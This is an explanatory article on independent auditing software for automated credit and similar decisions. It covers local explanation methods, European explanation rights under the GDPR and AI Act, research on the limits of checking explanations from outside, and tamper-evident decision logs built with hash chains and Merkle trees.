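# Trusted third-party auditing software for automated decisions and their explanations

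## Automated decisions, their explanations and the proposal for an independent auditing program

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes with little or no human involvement. Such systems approve and refuse loans, select tax returns for audit, and grant or deny visas. The organisation that runs the system often has to explain its decisions to the people affected, and it usually writes those explanations itself. It can therefore give reasons other than the real ones, and an outsider who sees only the outcome and the explanation has little to check them against. Trusted third-party auditing software is a proposed safeguard in which an independent body runs a secure, dedicated program that records each decision as it happens and checks both the decision and its explanation.

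A lender might use a confidential model to decide 10,000 loan applications a month and give each refused applicant a reason. The lender is the decision-maker, which means it runs the automated system and is responsible for its decisions. Each applicant is a decision subject, the person the lender makes a decision about. The third party is the auditor, which in this proposal consists of software, called the auditing program, and the body that runs it, called the operator.

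The lender can see everything, while the applicant sees her own data, the outcome and a sentence or two of explanation. What the auditor sees depends on the law, its contract with the lender and how engineers build the auditing program. A lender with a valuable model will want the auditor to see as little as possible.

### Explaining a single decision

Credit models can combine hundreds of inputs in ways that a short letter could not reproduce. The applicant instead gets a local explanation, a simple account of why the model gave its output in one case. Common methods include LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. A made-up case small enough to work through by hand shows how they differ.

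Suppose the lender's model uses only three inputs. It starts from 68 points, the score of a typical applicant who pays €500 a month on existing debts, has held the same job for 48 months and lives in a district with an average default rate. Anna pays €700 a month, has held her job for 12 months and lives in a district where many borrowers have defaulted. The model takes off 8 points for the higher debt, 4 for the newer job and 6 for the district. It takes off another 2 because it treats high debt and a new job as worse together than apart. Anna ends with 48 points, and the lender refuses her because it requires at least 54. All the deductions except the one for the district would shrink in proportion as her figures approached the typical ones.

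LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of Anna's application and runs each through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For Anna, they would be roughly 5 points lost for each extra €100 of monthly debt payments, 2 points gained for each further year in the job, and 6 points lost for the district. LIME only needs to query the model, not inspect its internals. However, the formula holds only for applications close to Anna's, and it depends on how the software generates the altered copies.

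SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. It divides the gap between Anna's score and a reference score among her inputs. With the typical applicant as the reference, the gap is 20 points. The method starts from the typical applicant, swaps in Anna's figures one at a time, measures how much each swap changes the score, and averages the changes over every possible order. Anna's debt lowers the score by 8 points if it goes in before her job and 10 if it goes in after, so its share is 9. Her job lowers it by 4 or 6 points, which averages to 5, and her district lowers it by 6 in any order. The shares add up to exactly 20, a property that is much of the method's appeal. Three inputs have six orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so working software estimates the averages, usually against many reference applicants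 instead of one.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. The lender might write to Anna, "If your monthly debt payments had been €580 instead of €700, we would have approved the loan." This is true because the change would bring her to exactly 54 points. But she would also have got the loan with either 48 months in her job or an address in an average district, so a lender that sends one counterfactual has chosen it from several.

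### Why a lender might give false reasons

Suppose that most people in Anna's district belong to one ethnic minority. A letter that names the district as the reason invites a discrimination claim, so the lender has a motive to name her debts instead. It may also have less sinister motives, such as keeping its formula from competitors or from applicants who would arrange their affairs to suit it. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) accept both concerns as legitimate grounds against full disclosure. A stock reason is also cheaper to send than an accurate one, and less likely to start an argument.

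The risk of discovery is small, so it does little to offset these motives. Anna sees one decision and cannot run the model again with different figures. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who cannot learn why an algorithm turned them down cannot challenge a discriminatory or mistaken decision. It adds that companies using such systems then risk operating without adequate scrutiny.

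Every local explanation leaves something out, so omission alone does not make one false. A more useful test is whether the applicant could rely on it. An explanation is faithful when it matches how the model behaves on the case and on similar cases. A letter that gives Anna's existing debts as the reason for refusing her loan simplifies the model a great deal, but it is faithful, at least for what it covers. She can act on it, because with payments of €580 she would have got the loan. A letter that gives her income as the reason is false, because the model does not use income and no pay rise would have changed the outcome.

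A case between the two arises if the lender picked the debt reason to hide the district's influence. Every word of the letter is then accurate, but the explanation is still manipulated, meaning that the decision-maker chose or altered it to hide what drove the decision. A program that checks only whether stated reasons are true would catch the income letter but miss this one. Researchers call the wider practice fairwashing, which means making an unfair system look fair by manipulating explanations or audit evidence.

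### The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, the demand for explanations rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision and lists an explanation among the safeguards.

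Lawyers long disputed whether these provisions give people a right to an explanation of decisions in their own cases. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice held that they do. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic behind the assessment, and the company claimed trade secrecy. In 2019 a federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law because the information it gave CK did not let her understand how her score was produced. The company had told her the score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received equal weight.

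CK then tried to have that ruling enforced. The city of Vienna refused, although the company had supplied nothing further, so she went to the city's administrative court. The court found clear indications that the company had given her incorrect information. The score she had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to afford €10 a month. The court pointed out that if the right of access did not include some way to verify the answer, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless.

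An expert whom they appointed drew up a list of what CK would need:

- the personal data that went into the assessment
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to hand over other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

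The Court of Justice did not adopt that list, but held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, and the complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation. If the Vienna court found that the actual profiling differed from the score CK had received, the company would have to explain the difference.

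Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The judges held that EU law precludes such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

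The words "actually applied" matter greatly for the auditing proposal because they make a plausible but false explanation a breach of the law. The ruling also gives an independent body access to confidential material, but that body's job is to balance interests. The ruling leaves open how an official who has the company's formula could tell whether it produced the disputed score. A supervisory authority can legally demand all the information it needs, but this power does not give it a technical way to verify that the information is genuine.

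Alongside the GDPR's right, Article 86 of the AI Act now lets a person demand clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the act's Annex III, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing trade association Leaseurope notes, so the lender's model would fall within this category. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which is one reason its practical effect is likely to be limited, according to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc.

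Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful that the right has had much force since then. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, including the rules that classify them, to 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same two dates for the act's general application and for these rules. For sixteen months, then, the right to an explanation formally applies, but the rules that define the systems it covers do not. The amended act also covers systems already in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, that could leave a lender outside Article 86 for as long as it kept an old model unchanged. Anna is therefore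 safer relying on the GDPR.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a dedicated program that records and verifies decisions seems to have more than one origin. Independent monitoring is the oldest part. In 1992 the legal scholar Paul Schwartz, whom Kroll and colleagues quote, argued that the law should respond to government data processing with transparent systems, limited rights for individuals, and independent governmental monitoring of the processing.

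*Accountable Algorithms*, published in its final form in 2017, supplied much of the technical core. It starts from a weakness in the usual remedy, disclosure. Publishing a rule does not show that anyone used it, so a person singled out for a search or an audit can still wonder whether an official picked her on a whim. Publishing source code helps little with machine learning, because the code shows how the system learned, not the decision rule it drew from the data. Kroll and colleagues propose instead that organisations design their systems to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they consistently applied an announced set of rules to every decision.

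The tools come from cryptography. A commitment is a published value that binds its author to hidden data, such as a model's weights, without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. A lender could use them to show that it applied one fixed rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret. But according to the article, a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one, and tools added to a finished system are much weaker than tools built in from the start.

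*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report with 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes, examined how AI developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders can check. It recommended third-party auditing as an alternative to self-assessment, and audit trails that record critical information about how developers build and deploy a system. The auditing proposal was still at an early stage, and the report called for a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. It also cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

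The next year, a shorter article in *Science*, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), extended the discussion to explanations. It describes an auditor who gains access to restricted information and then either vouches for the developer's claims or publishes the information in anonymised or aggregated form. It requires explanations to reflect a model's underlying behaviour accurately and warns developers against using explanation techniques to mislead. It describes turning these principles into something outsiders can verify as still an open challenge. It also cites a proposal by Gregory Falco and colleagues, published the same year, that combines independent risk assessment, standardised audit trails and independent checks on whether organisations follow the rules.

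Most parts of the auditing program have already been proposed, but as separate mechanisms. In Avin and colleagues' scheme, developers document their own systems and auditors examine the documents. The auditing program takes the recording away from the decision-maker and combines it with a check on every explanation. In 2022, the Vienna court came close to asking for this, though as a matter of legal procedure rather than software. It asked the Court of Justice whether a company could disclose its secrets only to an authority or court, which would then verify independently that the applicant had received accurate information.

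### What the program would do

For the lender's 10,000 monthly applications the work falls into six tasks, in this order.

1. Receive the case. The program takes in the applicant's data, the model's score, the lender's decision and the reason in the letter. It should get them when the lender decides, before anyone knows which applicants will complain.
2. Record it. The program stores the case so that the lender cannot later change or remove it unnoticed. Some laws already oblige organisations to keep logs, but a log in the lender's own custody is weaker evidence against the lender.
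3. Tie it to a model. Lenders replace their models from time to time, and a dishonest one could show the auditor a model it does not use. The program therefore needs proof that one particular, fixed version turned Anna's data into 48 points.
4. Test the model. The program submits applications of its own, for instance Anna's with a different district, and compares the results. This works only if the lender's system cannot recognise the tests and treat them differently.
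5. Check the explanation. If the letter promises that debt payments of €580 would have changed the outcome, the program tries that figure. It also looks for influential inputs that the letter leaves out.
6. Report. Anna needs to know whether her letter holds up, a supervisory authority may need the formula, and the public might get only the number of decisions that failed a check that month.

An error early in this sequence makes the later checks unreliable. If the lender submits 9,000 cases and withholds the 1,000 most embarrassing, the remaining checks can run correctly and still find nothing wrong. If it submits every case but gives the program the wrong model, the program tests a model that was not used to make the decisions. Much of the design effort therefore goes into the second and third tasks, which have little to do with the explanations themselves.

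The sequence is also expensive and intrusive, and a lender could reasonably ask that the auditor only collect the decisions and the letters and look for contradictions among them, without examining the model. This would protect the trade secret completely, but researchers have proved that an auditor with only those materials cannot verify any individual explanation on its own.

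## What can be checked from decisions and explanations alone

Anna could attempt such an audit alone, using her own data, the outcome and her letter. A consumer group could instead collect letters from thousands of applicants and compare them. With enough cases, and some freedom to choose them, the group can establish a fair amount about the decisions but much less about the explanations.

### A single letter

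Suppose Anna's letter gives her existing debts as the reason. She can check that the reason fits her, because she knows that she pays €700 a month on them. She can also check that it fits the outcome, since high debts are a reason to refuse a loan. She cannot check whether the lender refuses other people with the same debts.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, proved that examining a single case, however carefully, cannot close this gap. The title refers to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason. The paper divides a model's inputs into legitimate features and those the decision-maker does not want to mention, because the law forbids their use or because they are commercially sensitive.

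Every possible rule that decides loans from legitimate features alone either refuses or approves a person with Anna's data. Reversing all of a rule's answers turns a rule that refuses her into one that approves her, and vice versa, so exactly half of these rules refuse her. An honest lender using one of those rules could have sent the same refusal with the same letter, whatever her lender's real reason was, so Anna cannot tell her lender from an honest one.

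The result holds even though the article assumes strict rules, under which the decision-maker must explain every decision completely and never contradict the outcome. Vaguer letters would leave Anna worse off. The proof concerns only what she can verify, not how often lenders give false reasons.

### Incoherent pairs

Comparing two cases can reveal a false explanation that one case alone would not. If a bouncer says he is turning you away because of your white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes were not the true reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair when they have the same legitimate features but different decisions.

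Suppose another applicant, Ben, also pays €700 a month and has held his job for 12 months, but lives in an average district. Without the district deduction, he scores 54 points, exactly the pass mark, and the lender approves him.

A rule that uses only legitimate features must treat Anna and Ben alike, so one incoherent pair like theirs proves that something else affected the decision. Conversely, if no incoherent pair existed among the possible applications, the decisions would depend on legitimate features alone. An earlier version of the article, *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), proves both claims. So if a lender hides a decisive feature, at least one incoherent pair must exist, and searching for it requires only data and decisions, not explanations. But a search guaranteed to find one would have to cover every combination of inputs, which is infeasible for a large model. An incomplete search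 that finds nothing does not clear the lender, although most applicants probably want that reassurance.

Whether the pair also proves deceit depends on how the letter explains the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that an explanation works like a rule, so the stated reason always leads to the stated decision. If Anna's letter presented her debts and her short time in the job as sufficient grounds for refusal, Ben's approval shows that it was false. But a counterfactual letter, such as "With payments of €580 we would have approved the loan", would still be true after Ben's approval, and the pair would show only that the letter left out the district. A lender could exploit this gap. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that studies have found that when several valid counterfactuals exist, it is often possible to pick one that avoids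 sensitive attributes.

The search also depends on a correct list of legitimate features. Le Merrer and Trédan leave aside proxies, which are permitted features that closely track forbidden ones. If the consumer group accepts the district as legitimate, Anna and Ben no longer form an incoherent pair, and comparing people within one district will never reveal that the district is a proxy for ethnicity. Outsiders may also not know all the inputs, so a lender could dispute any apparent pair by pointing to another difference between the two applicants, such as their savings.

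### How many pairs a search needs

Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset to measure how often incoherent pairs occur. The dataset describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each as a good or bad risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on it, with an average accuracy of about 77%. They then took 50 customers held out of the training data and replaced four of each customer's features (employment, sex and personal status, age, and foreigner status) with those of each of the other 49 in turn. Replacing all four features changed 4.25% of the decisions on average.

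The number of pairs an auditor needs follows from that percentage. If each pair has a probability p of being incoherent, and the pairs are independent, the chance that n pairs all look innocent is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the risk of error that the auditor will accept gives

n = ln(error) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.0425 and an error of 1%, this is −4.605 / −0.0434, or just over 106, so the auditor needs 107 pairs. The article gives 160 for 99% confidence, but that is the number needed for 99.9%. Its other four figures also fit 99.9%, and it appears to have swapped the numbers for employment and age. The requirements recalculated from the published percentages are as follows.

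| Features swapped | Decisions changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The correction reduces the work of detection by about a third, but Anna still cannot file a hundred loan applications under altered identities. For an auditor with the right to submit test applications, 107 pairs take very little computing. The harder tasks are obtaining that right and keeping the lender from recognising the tests. Le Merrer and Trédan note that a provider could limit the number of queries or ban people who send too many. They also put random values into one protected feature at a time, which changed 8.09% of decisions, but they warn that a provider might spot such artificial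 profiles.

An auditor does not know p in advance, and it varied between the 30 networks with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. For a network one standard deviation below the average, p is 1.12% and the number of pairs needed rises to 409. p depends on how strongly the lender discriminates, so slight discrimination takes more pairs to detect. Suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants from a favoured group and 40% of otherwise identical applicants from another, and never approves someone from the second group whose counterpart it would refuse. Le Merrer and Trédan derive a formula by which 10% of matched pairs are then incoherent, so 44 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. If the approval rates are 50% and 49%, the auditor needs 459 pairs.

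A group that can only collect real cases has to wait for twins like Anna and Ben to appear by chance. The lender's 10,000 monthly applicants form about 50 million pairs. If the lender used 20 legitimate yes-or-no features, all independent and evenly split, about 48 pairs would match on every feature, and at a rate of 4.25%, two of those matching pairs would be incoherent. With four possible values per feature, the group would need about 1.3 million applicants, or eleven years of the lender's cases, before it could expect its first match. Real applicants resemble one another more than this calculation assumes, but exact twins are still rare when the inputs include sums of money. Members would also have to show the group their savings and employment records, a privacy problem that Le Merrer and Trédan acknowledge.

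### Plausible reasons for almost any decision

A consumer group might check whether the letters make sense taken together, without requiring any two cases to be identical. Zhou and Joachims (2022), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how much a sensible-looking reason is worth as evidence. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose likelihood of reoffending had been scored by a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS, and set aside 1,235 of them as test cases.

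A reason counted as plausible if it fitted the defendant, had statistical support in the other defendants' records, and mentioned at most two features of the criminal history or current charge. It could never mention race, sex or age. Zhou and Joachims counted how many decisions had at least one plausible reason in their favour. They did this for COMPAS and for three artificial systems: one that ranked defendants by race, one based on who actually reoffended, and one that decided at random.

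COMPAS had a plausible reason available for 91.5% of its decisions, the racist system for 88.2%, and the random system for 83.2%. The results are close because 846 of the 1,235 defendants, or about 68%, had plausible reasons available for either a high-risk or a low-risk decision. Any decision in those cases is defensible, so the four systems could differ only on the remaining 389. A defendant who receives a well-supported reason therefore learns something about past defendants but almost nothing about the system that judged him.

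Zhou and Joachims then supposed that everyone's data, decisions and reasons were public. They applied measures from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). The most revealing was sufficiency, which is the share of people who got the same decision among everyone the letter's stated reason fits, including those given a different reason. If Anna's letter cites debts above €600 a month, and the lender refused 670 of the 1,000 applicants with such debts, the sufficiency of her letter is 0.67. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 randomly drawn matching cases are enough to estimate this share to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, and a consumer group could check that many for any common reason.

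Interpreting the result is harder. With reasons of up to three features, average sufficiency was 0.62 for the racist system and 0.67 for the system with perfect foresight. An auditor who saw either number alone could not tell which system had produced it. Reasons have to be short for people to understand them, and short reasons fit any complicated system badly, so a low score may result from either brevity or deceit. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold for telling the two apart. Other measures would not necessarily help, because researchers define faithfulness in conflicting ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an explanation can pass under one definition and fail under another.

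The most telling check was a comparison. Zhou and Joachims recalculated the scores after allowing race as a possible reason.

| System | Decisions with a plausible reason | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.5% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Ranked by race | 88.2% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Perfect foresight | 91.7% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 83.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Sufficiency rose by 0.30 for the racist system and barely changed for the others. A consumer group could run the same test on Anna's lender by adding the district to the list of possible reasons and seeing how much better the list accounts for the decisions. This test doesn't use the lender's letters. Zhou and Joachims therefore doubt that a right to an explanation does much by itself to verify a decision system, and think it is more effective for outsiders to examine many decisions.

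The test somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the racist system used only race. A lender that gave ethnicity a small weight among hundreds of inputs would produce a much smaller jump, perhaps no larger than the 0.02 for COMPAS. Some increase is normal, since an extra feature makes the reasons more specific. For COMPAS, the share of defendants whose reason nobody else received rose from 4% to nearly 8%. The auditor must also suspect the right feature and have data on it. Data on districts is easy to get, since every address includes one, but data on ethnicity is harder to get.

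### How many cases it takes to check explanations

None of this directly measures whether the lender's explanations match its model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data an auditor would need to measure that. The auditor, which could be a regulator or a group of users, receives only a random sample of cases with the decision and explanation for each.

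An explanation in their framework consists of a region of similar cases and a simple rule that is supposed to describe the model's decisions there. Anna's letter might say that the lender refuses applicants who pay more than €600 a month on debts and have held their job for less than two years. The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is to refuse them. Three quantities describe how well such explanations work:

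- The local loss is the share of cases in the region that the model decides differently from the rule. If 1,000 applicants fit the description and the lender approved 80 of them, Ben included, the local loss is 8%.
- The explainability loss is the share of all explanations whose local loss reaches a limit, γ, that the auditor chooses. With a limit of 10%, an explainability loss of 3% means that 3 explanations in 100 are unacceptable. A simple average would hide the difference between a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones.
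- The locality, λ, is the share of all cases that fall inside the smallest region used by any explanation. It is a measure of size, not quality.

The auditor's task is to estimate the explainability loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that splits the sample in two and checks the explanations in one part against the decisions in the other. Their Theorem 4.2 guarantees that it succeeds with a sample of the order of

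1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the margin of error that the auditor allows on the limit γ, and ε₂ is the margin on the final estimate. When the regions are small, the λ in the second term dominates, and halving the smallest region roughly doubles the data required.

Theorem 4.1 shows that a cleverer method could not avoid this dependence. For any auditing method and almost any population of cases, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality λ on which the method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than about

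c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two margins and c₀ and c₁ are constants. As the margins shrink, the dependence on λ approaches 1/λ, as in Theorem 4.2.

To judge a rule, the auditor needs to see other cases inside its region, and small regions rarely contain any. Seeing a few cases in each of many regions is not enough to estimate the overall proportion of bad explanations well. The proof constructs two families of models that have different proportions of bad explanations but give such an auditor identical statistics, so the auditor cannot tell which family is in use.

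Suppose a letter places Anna in the upper or lower half of applicants on each of 20 independent inputs. Her region then contains 2⁻²⁰ of all applicants, slightly less than one in a million. The lender would need more than eight years to decide a million other cases, and only about one of them would fall in her region. The group cannot tell from one case whether the rule is right 95% of the time or 60%, and collecting the 150 needed for a rough estimate would take about 1,300 years. If the region contained 1% of applicants, 100 new cases would fall into it every month and the group could check the letter in six weeks.

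Whether real explanations cover closer to a millionth or a hundredth of cases depends on the method and the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in one artificial dataset, with cases on three concentric spheres, a linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. They expect similar problems, particularly on images, with LIME and with gradient methods, which explain a decision by how sensitive the output is to each input. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports their negative result from learning theory, where many small, separate regions also increase the number of samples required.

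Explanations are easier to check for a lender's data than for images. The data come as a table with a moderate number of columns, and Anchors, a method that produces rules like the one in Anna's letter, looks for the largest region where its rule mostly holds. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check Anchors explanations of low-dimensional tables. A regulator could make such checks easier by requiring every explanation to cover, say, at least 1% of applicants, although a broad rule will usually have more exceptions than a narrow one.

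The theorems have other limits. Theorem 4.1 is a worst-case result, so it shows that some models defeat the auditor, but not that every lender's model does. It is also weaker than the example of Anna's region might suggest, because with both margins at 1% and a locality of 2⁻²⁰, the constants in the proof guarantee failure only for audits of up to about 13,000 cases. SHAP falls outside the framework because its scores do not come with a region or a rule. Passing the audit would not make a lender trustworthy, since an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead in some other way.

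### What an honest explanation adds

Even if the lender is honest, its letters may tell recipients little beyond the decisions themselves. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from what the recipient already knows about the kind of model in use. Once recipients learn the decision, they can rule out every model of that kind that would have decided the case differently. The paper calls an explanation informative if it also rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that was still possible given the decision.

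For complex models, common explanations fail this test. Suppose Anna knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, with no limit on the number of questions. Neither SHAP values nor a rule with exceptions would let her conclude anything with certainty about how the model treats other applicants. An ordinary counterfactual wouldn't either. If she learns that payments of €580 would have got her the loan, she still can't be sure that payments of €570 would have, because a sufficiently complex model could approve one and refuse the other.

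Günther and colleagues prove that these results hold for any finite number of explanations, so pooling explanations does not help. For rules, the proof requires that their regions do not overlap. This is consistent with Theorem 4.2, which gives a probably accurate estimate of how often explanations fail, whereas Günther and colleagues ask what a recipient can rule out with certainty. They leave weaker, probabilistic conclusions to future work, though a consumer group might reasonably accept those.

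Explanations become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, for instance that a decision tree has no more than a fixed number of questions. A stronger explanation can also be informative. If the lender guaranteed that €580 was the smallest change of any kind that would have reversed the decision, Anna would know that the lender refuses everyone who differs from her by less. Practical software searches for a nearby change but doesn't guarantee that it is the smallest. In either case, applicants would have to take the lender's word, because a complex model can match a simple one on any finite set of cases they collect.

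Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users, including those coordinated by campaigning organisations, are never in a position to audit explanations. This goes further than their results for simple tables, but it fairly describes the situation with a lender that uses hundreds of inputs. They think the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the full model and its parameters or even to the training data, but they leave open how much access would be enough. Le Merrer and Trédan also suggest cryptographic proofs, which might reduce the access the auditor needs. Either way, the auditor must first know that it has all of the lender's cases, Ben's as well as Anna's.

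## Recording decisions so that the record cannot be quietly changed

Suppose Anna complains in March about a refusal from the previous October. By then the lender has a motive to alter her figures, replace the reason it gave or delete her case. If the auditing program received the case in October, its log can settle the dispute, provided that nobody could have edited the log since then without being detected. Cryptography makes such edits detectable with little computation, but it does not ensure that the records contain enough information to re-examine a decision.

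### What one record must hold

An examiner should be able to run Anna's decision again and get the same result. Her record therefore needs:

- the input, exactly as the model received it. If Anna gave her start date on the form and the lender's software converted it to 12 months, the record needs both, because a conversion error would otherwise escape notice.
- the model version, identified by a fingerprint of the model file. A label such as "version 4" is not enough, since the lender could attach it to a different file.
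- the settings outside the model. With a pass mark of 48 instead of 54, the same model and the same score would have got Anna the loan.
- the random seed, which is the number from which software generates its random choices. LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs can give slightly different explanations. Without the seed, the lender could blame any discrepancy on chance.
- the output, meaning both the score of 48 and the refusal, because a member of staff may have overruled the model.
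- the explanation, including the wording of the letter and the way the lender produced it. For SHAP values this includes the reference applicant, since a different one would give Anna different shares.
- the time, by the program's own clock. It shows which model and settings were in force, and whether the lender wrote the reason before or after Anna complained.

If loan officers take part in decisions, the record should cover them too. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems decide together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that stores who approved an action, when, and what the system showed that person beforehand.

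The program also has to write every record in the same format. "700" and "700.00" have different fingerprints, so a harmless change of format would look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a standard encoding that sets the order of the fields and the form of the numbers.

### What European law requires

The AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the data that produced a match. It does not mention explanations or random seeds for a credit model, and a log could probably serve all three purposes without allowing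 anyone to rerun Anna's decision.

Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use them. A lender that uses a model it developed is both. If financial services law regulates the lender's internal governance, the lender must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. A dispute can last much longer than six months, as CK's did with Dun & Bradstreet, which took more than five years.

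None of the three articles requires the lender to make its log tamper-evident or to let anyone else keep it. The European Union has also postponed them, so they will not apply to credit models until 2 December 2027. Older systems that remain unchanged are exempt. That exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, such as a tax office's model, but has no end date for the lender's.

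### Linking eight decisions in a chain

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes if the data change. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes from a record of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

Take eight loan decisions, D1 to D8, with Anna's as D3. A hash chain combines each record with the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the program computes

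h1 = H(D1), h2 = H(h1 ‖ D2), h3 = H(h2 ‖ D3), and so on up to h8 = H(h7 ‖ D8).

If the lender later changes Anna's €700 to €900, h3 changes, and so does every hash from h4 to h8. An auditor who noted h8 at the time can recompute the chain from the stored records and see that the result no longer matches. Anyone who controls the log can instantly recalculate all eight hashes, so without the auditor's copy of h8, the chain can't show whether the lender has changed a record.

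Chains are also clumsy for checking single cases. To show that Anna's record is part of h8, the program would have to supply h2 and all five records after hers, which belong to other people. In a log of 10,000 decisions, the average applicant would need about 5,000 later records.

### Arranging them in a tree

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The program first hashes each record separately to get the leaves, L1 to L8. It then hashes each pair of neighbouring leaves together, and repeats this with the resulting hashes until only one remains, called the root.

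```
                      R8
              /                \
         N1234                  N5678
        /     \                /     \
     N12       N34          N56       N78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
```

In the usual construction, L3 = H(0 ‖ D3) and N34 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4). The prefixes 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a hash from the middle of the tree as a record. Like h8 in the chain, R8 depends on every record below it.

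To prove that Anna's record is in the log, the program gives her the hashes L4, N12 and N5678. She, or software acting for her, then does the following.

1. Hash her own record to get L3.
2. Combine L3 with L4 to get N34.
3. Combine N12 with N34 to get N1234.
4. Combine N1234 with N5678 and compare the result with the published root R8.

If they match, her record was in the tree when the program computed the root, and she has seen nobody else's data. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 10,000 decisions needs up to 14 hashes, because the next power of two is 2¹⁴, or 16,384. At 32 bytes each, that is 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured the same proof size for a log of AI agents' actions. A full year of the lender's decisions would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

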